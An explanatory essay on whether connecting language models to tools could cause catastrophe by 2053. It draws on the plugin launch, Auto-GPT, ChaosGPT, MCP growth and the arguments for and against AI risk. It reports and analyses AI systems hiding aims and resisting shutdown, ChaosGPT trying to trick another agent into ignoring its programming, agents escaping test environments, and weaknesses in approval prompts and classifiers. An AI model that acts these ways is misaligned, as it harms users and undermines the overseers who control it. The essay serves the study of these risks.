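# Could connecting a language model to many external tools lead to catastrophe within thirty years?

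## What the question asks and where it came from

A language model is a program trained to continue text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models. By itself, a language model can only output text, but it can be connected to tools, which are outside programs or services that it can call, such as a web browser, a mailbox, a code interpreter or a laboratory robot. In March 2023 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT call tools made by other companies, which it named "plugins", and within weeks hobbyists were running language models in loops as self-directed agents. Some observers thought that a few more generations of models, with the right tools, would produce a system able to cause a catastrophe. Others called the fear speculative. The plugins are gone, but the argument continues because models now have far more access to outside software than they did in 2023.

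### How a text-only model acts

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, explains tool use with the example of a question about the weather in Paris. The developer first writes a description of a tool, giving its name (get_weather), what it does and the input it takes, which here is a location. OpenAI's software places that description in the model's prompt along with the user's question. Because OpenAI has trained the model on this format, the model responds with a call instead of an answer. The call is a short structured text containing the tool's name and the location "Paris". It has no effect outside the conversation until the developer's program reads it, runs the real weather query and gets back a temperature of 25 degrees. The program then sends the model the tool description, the question, the call and the result, and the model continues this text with a sentence saying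 that it is 25°C in Paris today.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same arrangement and adds that the model "never runs anything on its own". That is correct, but the distinction between writing a call and running it matters little in practice if a developer's program sends every email for which the model writes a call. The user's protection depends on which calls the developer lets the program run and whether a person must approve them first.

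Repeating the step turns a chatbot into an agent. In Anthropic's standard recipe, the developer writes a loop that runs the tools, feeds back the results and continues until the model's reply contains no further calls. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) describes a user asking ChatGPT for help preparing for a meeting, which may trigger calls to a calendar, recent Slack messages, related emails and Google Drive documents. Each result joins the text from which the model produces its next call, so a line in an email can change what the agent looks up next. This is useful, but it also makes prompt injection possible, in which someone plants text in material that an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction.

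A language model's ability does not grow in proportion to the number of tools it has. Tool descriptions take up room in the prompt, and OpenAI suggests offering fewer than about 20 functions at the start of a turn for better accuracy. Its newer models can work with more tools by searching a larger catalogue and loading only those a task needs.

### The plugin launch of March 2023

OpenAI launched plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023. Its announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), lists twelve outside partners: Expedia, FiscalNote, Instacart, KAYAK, Klarna, Milo, OpenTable, Shopify, Slack, Speak, Wolfram and Zapier. Many handled ordinary errands such as booking travel or ordering groceries. Wolfram supplied reliable mathematics, and Zapier, whose business is linking web services, offered a way to reach users' accounts on other services.

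OpenAI ran two further plugins itself and restricted both. The browser could fetch web pages but could not submit forms, so it could not be used to buy or book anything. The code interpreter ran programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them from affecting anything outside it, with no internet access. OpenAI first gave access to a small number of developers and paying subscribers.

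OpenAI was open about the risks of plugins. Until then, it wrote, a language model could only "emit text" unaided. With plugins, a model might take harmful or unintended actions, and might make it easier for people to defraud, mislead or abuse others. OpenAI also warned of "mistaken or misaligned actions". A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. OpenAI's red teamers, who attack a product before release to find its weaknesses, had found ways for plugins without safeguards to carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions and misuse information users passed to them.

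Everything on that list is fraud, spam or a breach of privacy. Commentators on AI risk forums soon argued that much worse was possible. They accepted that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could not destroy civilisation, but thought that a few more iterations of the model, with a feedback loop running through some combination of plugins, might produce an agent capable of catastrophe. By then, they argued, the economy would depend too heavily on such systems for anyone to switch them off.

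One early objection was that plugins changed very little, since developers could already connect GPT-4 to any program they liked. The reply was that OpenAI seemed to have trained the model specifically to use plugins, which outsiders could not do, and that an official product would reach far more people, including some who would assume someone had checked that it was safe. I think both sides had a point, but neither addressed the weakest part of the original claim.

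A system able to cause a catastrophe will cause one only if somebody directs it to or if it goes badly wrong by itself.

### Auto-GPT, BabyAGI and ChaosGPT

Developers built the feedback loop almost at once. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released Auto-GPT, a free program that used GPT-4 to pursue goals. The user typed in a goal, and the program had the model break it into tasks, rank them, carry them out with web searches and other tools, save notes to files as a kind of memory, and revise the task list. BabyAGI, from the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima, worked similarly, and GPT-4 wrote its code. Auto-GPT quickly rose to the top of GitHub, the main site for sharing software. Much of the alarm came from how little effort these programs had taken to build. People had been reassured by the thought that language models were not agents, but a modest amount of code had turned one into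 something that at least behaved like an agent.

Users found that Auto-GPT went off on tangents, left work unfinished and got stuck in loops that accomplished nothing. One user who had tried both programs found that they lost track of the task even when writing blog posts from a ready-made list, and concluded that the small corrections a person makes in an ordinary chat had mattered more than anyone noticed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* likewise reported that such agents struggled with long-term planning and repeated mistakes. The Center, a research non-profit, still considered them a step towards dangerous autonomy because they reduced human oversight.

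In April 2023 a user gave ChaosGPT, a modified version of Auto-GPT, the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality, and set it to run until it succeeded. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, it searched Google for the most destructive weapons, identified the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device tested in 1961, and planned a tweet to attract followers interested in such weapons. It also started a second agent to help with the research. When that agent replied that it was focused on peace, ChaosGPT tried to trick it into ignoring its programming, failed, and returned to searching Google. Its only effect on the outside world was to post two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

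ChaosGPT is weak evidence for either side. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reported that the bot ran on GPT-3.5, which was already the older of OpenAI's models, so its incompetence is little evidence about later ones. A person gave it the goal of destroying humanity, so it also isn't an example of a model forming bad aims unprompted. The episode did show that someone was willing to try, and according to the Center for AI Safety, this was among the first things anyone did with Auto-GPT.

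### From twelve partners to a million tools

OpenAI now labels its plugin announcement outdated. Function calling, the mechanism in the Paris example, lets any developer describe any tool directly to a model. OpenAI predicted in 2023 that open standards would emerge, and in November 2024 Anthropic published one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A developer wraps a service in a small program called an MCP server, and any compatible agent can find and call the server's tools. Soria Parra (2025) announced in *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* that Anthropic was handing the protocol to a fund under the Linux Foundation, and listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that supported it.

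Anthropic publishes ready-made tools for general computer use, which let a model run typed commands and control a desktop or a browser. An agent with these tools can in principle use whatever a person with the same logins could use, without a purpose-built connection to each shop or bank.

Growth has been enormous by every measure, though each measure has a flaw. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) covers 124,267 distinct MCP servers and the 1,328,233 tools extracted from them. Many of those tools duplicate one another. For example, 18 of them send an email through Gmail, and the whole collection sorts into 58,915 separate capabilities. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) puts monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits at more than 700 million in November 2026, up from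 more than 90 million a year before, but downloads don't measure how much the kits are used. Counts of actual calls are scarcer. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that ChatGPT users' calls through MCP had reached 98 times their January level by August 2026, but it does not give the January level. ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない*, a Japanese report on a talk by the protocol's co-creator, gives an absolute figure for Claude of more than 1.2 billion calls a month in early 2026.

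What the tools can do matters more to the question of catastrophe than how many there are. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 public tools into those that read information, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the model, such as by editing a file or sending money. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the last group grew from 27% to 65% of usage, driven by general-purpose tools for operating a computer or browser. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, estimated usage from downloads and could not observe whether anyone used the tools after downloading them. Most of the tools that change something performed tasks of moderate consequence, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast.

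Estimates differ even on what these tools are for. Stein classed 67% of them as software development tools, while Tang and colleagues, who used a later and much larger collection and sorted it differently, put 85% outside that category.

Developers can also leave out the restraints that the first plugins had. *Detecting Shadow AI* is relevant here because it studies agents running on company computers without approval.

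Language models' tools have become more powerful since March 2023, when the browser tool could not fill in a form. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) quotes the MCP specification's warning that tools "represent arbitrary code execution", and a note in the documentation that a server installed on a user's machine runs with that user's permissions.

### What counts as a catastrophe, and by when

People in this debate have used "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes, so someone can consistently answer yes for one size and no for another.

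The lowest of three thresholds comes from law. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or deploying such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these kinds of conduct:

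- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it, so a disaster that a faulty tool would have produced anyway does not count. The statute also seems to exclude honest mistakes. An agent that destroyed a billion dollars' worth of data while trying to follow its user's orders would arguably fit none of the three headings. The statutory figures can still be used to measure the size of accidents, and they set the first threshold, a mass-casualty or billion-dollar event.

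The second threshold is a global catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. At today's population that is more than 800 million deaths, about 16 million times the number in the Californian statute. The definition is a convention that forecasting researchers have used. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of extinction research, notes that global catastrophic risks "lack a single crisp definition".

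The third threshold is extinction or the permanent loss of human control. The same review, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, counts a risk as existential if it could wipe out intelligent life from Earth prematurely or permanently destroy most of its potential. Loss of control falls under the second part of that definition. It need not kill anyone, so the third threshold differs from the second in kind as well as scale.

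An agent that spread destructive code through payment or hospital systems could cross the first threshold without coming close to the others. To kill a tenth of humanity, it would have to cause a vast physical disaster, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or a collapse in food supply, and the tools for that are much harder to get access to than an email account. Extinction would require the harm to reach even the most remote survivors. For a loss of control to be permanent, every later attempt to regain control would have to fail. Researchers can estimate how often billion-dollar accidents happen from records of past ones, but there can be no such record for human extinction.

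Counting from the first plugins in 2023, the thirty years end in 2053, and fewer than four have passed. The warnings in 2023 were about what could happen after a few more iterations of the model, and several have since been released. The absence of a global catastrophe by the end of 2026 is therefore evidence against the predictions that it would come soonest, but only slight evidence against predictions that it will come by the 2050s.

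## The case that tools and autonomy could lead to catastrophe

In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023), posted a few weeks after the plugin launch, the AI alignment researcher Seth Herd gave ten reasons to take programs like Auto-GPT seriously. He argued that their loop would make language models far more intelligent in practice because it supplied the planning and memory that human thinkers rely on. BabyAGI had taken about three days to build, and GPT-4 could learn to use other software from around 40 examples. Herd expected improvements to come just as easily, and predicted that within a year the internet would be full of bots coming up with ideas and acting on them. He wrote that ChaosGPT was too stupid to get far, but that every better model would make programs like it smarter, and anyone could start one.

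Some of the list was hopeful, because these agents take their goals and reason in English, so people can read their plans. But Herd also thought that attack was easier than defence, and concluded that the world would eventually need very strong global monitoring, including breaking all encryption. This remedy is odd, since encryption is one of the few areas of computer security where defenders have the advantage.

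When Herd later reviewed the list, he found that progress had been "a bit slower than I expected". Models were worse at step-by-step reasoning than he had assumed, because people rarely write down every step of their thinking, so the training text contains few examples. Agents also struggled to read web pages until developers gave them vision, and companies put more effort into better models than into better agents. He said developers had already found ways round the technical obstacles and the large companies were turning to agents, so the delay gives little reason to expect that dangerous agents will never arrive. He still expected agents to be the first dangerous form of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks, but he had become more hopeful about controlling them, because companies train language models to follow instructions as the user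 intended.

Herd's list mixes forecasts with arguments. The broader case that tools and autonomy could lead to catastrophe has five premises:

1. Tools let a model's output take effect without a person carrying it out.
2. Tools work in combination, and there are too many combinations for anyone to review.
3. Access, money and continued operation help with almost any goal, so capable agents will tend to seek them.
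4. Competition pushes companies to give agents more access.
5. Once people depend on agents, switching them off becomes costly.

### Removing the person in the middle

Bad advice from a chatbot has no effect until somebody acts on it. Researchers had therefore proposed controlling advanced AI by keeping it in a "box" from which it could output only text. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* (2023) objected that plugins abandoned this approach and set a precedent for more capable systems. It also noted that an OpenAI co-founder had once talked about treating POST requests, the web commands that submit data to a site, with much more caution.

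In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025), the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues accept that an isolated system can still influence the world by talking to its operators, but argue that internet access widens that influence enormously. They also argue that people underestimate how much someone can do online. The head of an organisation, for example, could now do the whole job remotely.

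Companies can measure how often people are still involved when a model acts. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). Anthropic could not see whether customers reviewed the work afterwards, or whether some of the actions were simulated. If 0.8% of the 1.2 billion calls a month that Claude was making through MCP in early 2026 were also irreversible, that would be nearly 10 million irreversible actions a month, though many of those would be ordinary emails.

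People also hand over more control as they get used to an agent. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they were still watching.

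In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code stopped asking for approval of each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a separate automatic check, called a classifier, now blocks commands it rates as dangerous. The company had tested this with 1,053 paid participants. The technology site 9to5Mac reports that the people in the study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and only about 5% after 50 prompts, while the classifier caught 89%.

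Tools do remove the human step, but that step protected people less than the argument assumes. People clicking through approval prompts stopped about one dangerous command in seven. The classifier does far better, but unlike a crowd of inattentive people, it is the same for every user, so a command that gets past it once will probably get past it everywhere. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who may by then be dealing with the hardest cases.

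### Combinations and permissions

Two tools that are harmless separately can be harmful together. A tool that reads private email and a tool that posts to a public website might each pass a safety review, but an agent with both can publish its user's correspondence. Reviewers would therefore need to check pairs of tools, and a set of n tools contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The twelve outside partners at the plugin launch make 66 pairs, which one person could review in a day or two. But one of the twelve was Zapier, which could act on more than 5,000 apps by the Center for AI Safety's count, and 5,000 apps make about 12.5 million pairs.

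A large company could review 12.5 million pairs. At a minute each, the work would take about 100 people one year. Reviewing every set of three would be infeasible, because 5,000 apps make nearly 21 billion of them, which would take more than 170,000 years of full-time work at the same rate. But counting combinations exaggerates the problem, because most are harmless, such as a weather service and a grocery shop, and reviewers can write rules for whole classes of tools. For example, one rule forbidding an agent to post publicly after reading private mail would cover a great many pairs.

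A more serious objection to counting tools at all is that a browser and a command line, which lets a model run typed commands, can already do most of what the plugins did. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or a code tool with an access key, so removing the Drive tool achieves little if the others remain. General-purpose tools made up only 14% of the tools in Stein's collection but 45% of downloads. What an agent can do therefore depends much more on which accounts, files and money it may use than on how many tools it has.

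This objection improves the premise. An agent with a browser and a command line can carry out an unlimited number of action sequences, so developers cannot review them all in advance. But they can still withhold access, such as the password to a bank account. Specialised tools still matter where general ones provide no access, as with laboratory equipment that isn't connected to a network.

Users do not always choose these permissions deliberately. Many agent programs read a list of tools from the project folder they are working in, according to *Detecting Shadow AI*, so a folder from someone else can add its own tools. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking methods, lists tampering with an agent's configuration as one.

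Agents can also write tools they lack. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and in 62% in February 2026. These figures mostly reflect human developers using coding assistants, and a single configuration file was enough for a server to count as AI-assisted. They suggest that the programming would no longer prevent agents from building their own tools, though they are not evidence that agents do so unprompted.

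### Why an agent might seek power

Tools and permissions give an agent the means to do harm. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) offered a reason why an agent with a harmless goal might use them. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems would try to protect themselves and acquire resources unless these tendencies were "explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue some of the same intermediate aims, because those aims improve their chances across a wide range of final goals and situations. An agent running an online shop and an agent looking for a cancer drug would both do better with more money, more account access and no interruptions.

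Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system with a strong aim of preserving itself would have to stop people from switching it off. While it was weaker than humans, its best strategy would be to hide that aim and behave well. Meanwhile, it could copy itself, pay people to do physical work or break into infrastructure. Once it no longer needed people, its surest protection would be to get rid of them. They argue that such an aim could come from current training methods. Developers train models to imitate humans, who want to survive, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. A system that could seize control of its own reward would get the most reward by doing so and then making sure that nobody could take that control back.

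Each step depends on the one before, and the last requires a system far more capable than its opponents. Bengio and colleagues do not claim to know how likely the outcome is, but they argue that a possible harm of this size justifies caution even when nobody can estimate its probability. That may be sound policy, but it does not show that agents would seek that much power.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

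- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for extinction needs the claim that an AI would seek power even if that meant wiping out humanity, but most of its defenders argue for something weaker. The philosopher Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without wanting to destroy every rival.

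Some researchers have tried to prove that agents will seek power. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, models an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Thorstad gives their definition of the power of a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward in s itself, V\*(s, γ) is the most the agent could collect from there onwards, γ is the weight it gives to later rewards, and E is an average over the rewards it might turn out to have. In plain terms, a state has more power if the agent can expect to do well from it whatever its goals are. Turner and colleagues proved that when one state offers all the options of another and more, it has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards. Shutdown offers only one option, which is to stay shut down. In a simplified case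 with six other states where the agent could settle, a random shuffle makes shutdown the best of the seven only one time in seven.

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusions drawn from it. He argues that avoiding shutdown is far less extreme than overthrowing humanity. The result also depends heavily on how one counts states. If the designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent only counted sheep, the same theorem would imply that most agents would enter the network and never leave. Training also does not assign values at random, just as it is no accident that Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her.

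His criticism of the mathematics is more convincing than his evidence about language models. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands why the plan is wrong, but only weak evidence about what an agent would do several hours into a difficult task, with nobody asking it about ethics.

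Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an agent that always chooses whatever best serves its goals, and draws those goals at random to represent complete ignorance of what they are. He finds that power is useful to most such agents, but proves that their options often cannot be ranked by power without knowing something about the goals. For example, access to a laboratory and access to a bank are useful for different things. The thesis that agents pursue power by default predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from random desires and finds that agents are biased towards leaving less to chance and keeping their desires unchanged. According to Thorstad, Gallow doubts that an agent keen to preserve its options would disempower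 humans, because it would then have fewer others to interact with.

An agent with a company's mailbox and a payment card is nowhere near absolute power, so instrumental convergence predicts little about how it will behave. But the criticisms don't address a smaller danger. Thorstad's criticism is about the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and an agent could do a billion dollars' worth of damage without seeking that. It would only have to take access that nobody had given it, because the access helped with its task, and then make a bad mistake.

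### Competition and dependence

About a week after OpenAI announced plugins, Anthropic connected its own model to Zapier. Under the heading "Competition overrules safety concerns", the Center for AI Safety wrote that OpenAI's decision had probably put pressure on Anthropic. The timing is weak evidence of this, since Anthropic could have been planning the connection for months. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems. They cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth around 10 quadrillion dollars, and compare the race to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when two governments risked nuclear war for a strategic advantage.

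The change to Claude Code is better evidence than the events of 2023 because it comes with a commercial figure. According to Anthropic figures reported by 9to5Mac, business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (batches of code submitted for inclusion in a product). A rival that kept asking for approval would sell a slower product. Anthropic also had evidence that the faster product was safer, so the example supports the claim that competition rewards autonomy, but not the claim that competition leads companies to sacrifice safety.

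Customers have their own reasons for caution. In a survey that Stein cites, 68% of organisations using agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. But commercial caution is least reliable against the largest harms, because a company bears much of the loss if its agent wipes its customer database and very little of it if the agent helps cause a pandemic or a financial crisis.

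More access also leads to dependence. Switching off an agent is easy while someone else can do its work, but a hospital that has closed its scheduling office cannot reopen it the same afternoon. Many agents run on the same few models, so a company that withdraws a faulty model also stops all the harmless agents built on it. The company could return to an earlier version, but only if that version does not share the fault. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded and run on their own machines.

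Dependence was still narrow in early 2026. Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of its customers' tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Stein notes that some regulators already track how much critical institutions rely on a small number of language models.

People could still shut down agents they depend on, even if doing so were very disruptive. Societies have shut down airports, factories and schools when they judged the alternative to be worse. Dependence would make people hesitate, and an accident that could be stopped in minutes could become a billion-dollar one if managers spent a day arguing about whether to turn the agents off. But dependence alone would make a loss of control permanent only if people chose to leave the agents on every time the question came up.

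### Three routes to disaster

People who warn about agents often mean agents with unintended aims. This is the only route that depends on instrumental convergence, and the only one in which the system itself might resist being stopped. That makes it the most plausible route to a permanent loss of control, but it also requires the most assumptions.

A model doesn't need a destructive goal of its own if a malicious user supplies one, as with ChaosGPT. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but users find ways around the training, and the tools work with other models too. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety asked what would happen when GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from the notoriously abusive forum 4chan, got access to the same plugins. Building a model that only answers questions would not help much. Bengio and colleagues propose building such a model, but admit that a user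 could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and reporting the results.

Stein cites cases in which criminals tricked agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a 2025 cyber-espionage campaign that used general-purpose coding tools. The thefts were thousands of times smaller than a billion dollars. The worry is that a competent agent could replace the accomplices a criminal would otherwise need, some of whom might have refused or gone to the police. Very few people want to kill a tenth of humanity, but with such agents, a small group that does would need to recruit fewer specialists.

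A disaster could also happen without anyone intending harm or any agent having the wrong aims. Stein describes a possible "agent bank run". Suppose a million people let agents manage their savings, and most of those agents run on the same model. A rumour about a bank appears online. Each agent reads it, judges that its user's money would be safer elsewhere and moves it within seconds, as the user would have wanted. Together they empty the bank before any official has heard the rumour. Human depositors also panic, but they react at different speeds, so their withdrawals are more spread out.

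The same thing could happen if a faulty update to a widely used model caused the same error in every agent built on it, or if many agents called emergency lines designed for human callers. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the problem, because each one might behave acceptably alone. Stein considers such risks mostly theoretical so far. A run on a large bank could cost more than a billion dollars in an afternoon, but that would fall far short of a global catastrophe.

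## The case that the danger is overstated

Most sceptics accept that AI can do harm but doubt that the harm will grow into a catastrophe. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, writes mostly about the harm it already does, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect criminals to misuse it. Some of the sceptics' reasons for doubt apply at every threshold of catastrophe, from a billion-dollar accident upwards, and others apply only to extinction.

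### Programs without aims

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2023) argued in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* that a language model had no plausible way to end humanity. He was writing about two weeks before OpenAI launched plugins. Smith wrote that people act spontaneously because sights, sounds and thoughts reach them all the time, whereas a language model receives text only when somebody provides it. He was answering a scenario in which AI systems rob a bank, pose as a university to order proteins from a laboratory, and pay someone to release the resulting bacterium. Smith replied that a language model couldn't deal with a bank or disguise its internet address unless people built and trained it specifically to do so.

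He then considered how humanity might die. He argued that letting a chatbot's text decide whether to launch nuclear weapons would be absurd, and that robots do not act by reading text. Terrorists could learn from a chatbot how to make a weapon, but the chatbot would have got the method from published writing that a determined person could find anyway. If a chatbot could talk people into releasing a plague, so could a cult or a despot, so the safeguards would already be too weak.

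Much of this is now out of date. Google had already demonstrated SayCan, a robot that carried out steps chosen by a language model. Companies have since built the connections Smith had in mind, including tools for making payments and operating a whole computer. An agent's own actions also give it steady input, and one instruction can start hours of work. In 2026, agents escaped their test environments and hacked other systems. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* discusses an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

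Smith's point about human choice has held up better. A person or a company decided to make each of those connections, and in most cases somebody could still remove it.

Smith also argued that a murderous model would give itself away. If its first crime were anything less than exterminating humanity, such as persuading people to put all their money into one company's shares, organisations would hear about it and be on guard. Bengio and colleagues think a capable system would behave well until it was strong enough to win, but then every weaker system would also have to hide its intentions, including those that were bad at deception. This is a good reason to expect warnings before an extinction, though not to expect that people will act on them. Smith's argument also doesn't rule out a billion-dollar accident, since the warning could itself be an accident of that size.

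Language models lack lasting aims only in the narrow sense that a model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. An agent's program runs the model in a loop and gives it the task each time, so the aim lasts as long as the loop runs. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay criticising Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that an AI system with no wants can still act as if it had them. A chess program, for example, has no desire to win but still chooses moves that help it win.

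Bender objects to the idea of a machine mind. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 and warned of "powerful digital minds". In a statement published by DAIR (2023), an AI research institute, Bender and her co-authors on an earlier critique of language models replied that such language "misattributes agency", and that builders are accountable for what their systems do. Interviewed for Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (2023), she called talk of AI taking over the world a distraction and a sales technique, because saying a product might end the world makes it sound very special.

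Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still holds that language models only manipulate the form of language, and that readers imagine a mind behind fluent text because that is how people make sense of any text. Joseph Weizenbaum saw this happen with ELIZA, the simple chatbot he published in 1966. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that he wouldn't see her conversations with it.

Companies gain from making their products seem powerful, but that isn't evidence that the products are safe. The damage also doesn't depend on whether the model has a mind. If a model writes a call to delete a database and a program runs it, the database is deleted whether or not the model understood the word "delete".

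Bender's argument counts against the idea of a machine plotting extinction, but at the lowest threshold it is a reason to worry more, because it makes expensive accidents look more likely. She cites research by Deborah Raji and colleagues on automated systems that failed because of bad design, faulty engineering or conditions their developers had not prepared for, while sellers overstated what the systems could do. A manager who imagines a careful mind behind the text will give an unreliable program more access than it should have.

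### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) offers the most developed alternative to the catastrophe scenarios. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, that its largest effects will take decades, and that controlling it requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean trivial.

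Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of products and the decision to use them, and argue that each has its own speed limit. Suppose a new model can plan hospital treatment better than most doctors. Before it affects any patient, somebody must build a product around it, regulators must approve the product, and hospitals must change how their staff work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take longest where mistakes have the worst consequences, which is also where an AI system could do the most damage.

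Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. An agent that became ten times better at planning still wouldn't have the password to the company's bank account or the authority to sign its contracts. Engineers already know how to impose such limits on ordinary software by giving each program only the permissions it needs, keeping logs, and installing automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI in ways like these to become a growing share of human work. They also argue that companies will avoid poorly controlled AI because it would make too many errors to be worth using.

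*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the labour market may still be recognisable in 2035, but denies that slow adoption makes AI normal, because slow adoption is evidence about institutions and very little evidence about the technology they are adopting. It also points out that some of the most dangerous institutions have not been slow, citing the Pentagon's request for unrestricted access to Anthropic's most advanced model for "all lawful purposes". That request counts against the claim that adoption is slowest where the stakes are highest, although asking for access to a model is very different from putting it in charge of weapons.

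The commercial argument works well for common errors but badly for rare ones. Agents running on Claude may already take about ten million irreversible actions a month. If one in a million of those were a serious mistake, there would be about ten a month. A company could make good money from such a product and might not notice the problem until one of the mistakes affected something as important as a payment system.

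The critique responds to the point about the gap between capability and power by arguing that the most powerful people are rarely the most intelligent, but they hire intelligent people, and an AI system with money could do the same. It also cites the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who lost to a computer in 1997 and argued for years afterward that a human and a computer playing together would beat a computer alone. By about 2013 the human no longer added anything. If the same happens in other work, keeping a person in charge will make the work worse, and companies will be tempted to remove that person.

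But the chess example also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Chess programs have been unbeatable for years and have no power, because nobody has connected them to anything except a chessboard. Agents are different only because people have given them access to tools, which Narayanan and Kapoor say people can control. Their argument is stronger as a claim about what is possible than as a forecast, because the forecast depends on companies withholding access that customers want to give.

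The forecast has two further limits. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities, which they regard as too unreliable to guide AI policy. Someone could accept their median and still think there was a one-in-twenty chance of disaster. They also make no forecast beyond a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's but not superintelligent. They say they don't know what would come after that, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers. If the decades of gradual change they describe take up most of the period to 2053, their argument makes an early catastrophe less likely but doesn't cover the last years.

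### The dispute over government intervention

In May 2026 the two returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's risks were abnormal, because AI can gain abilities that even its developers did not foresee. He concluded that the government might have to stop companies from selling products that were too dangerous.

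Kapoor and Narayanan concede in this essay that slow adoption protects people only from organisations that adopt slowly. A criminal with a downloaded model has no regulator to satisfy and no staff to retrain. For misuse, they argue instead that society can make itself harder to damage, which they call resilience.

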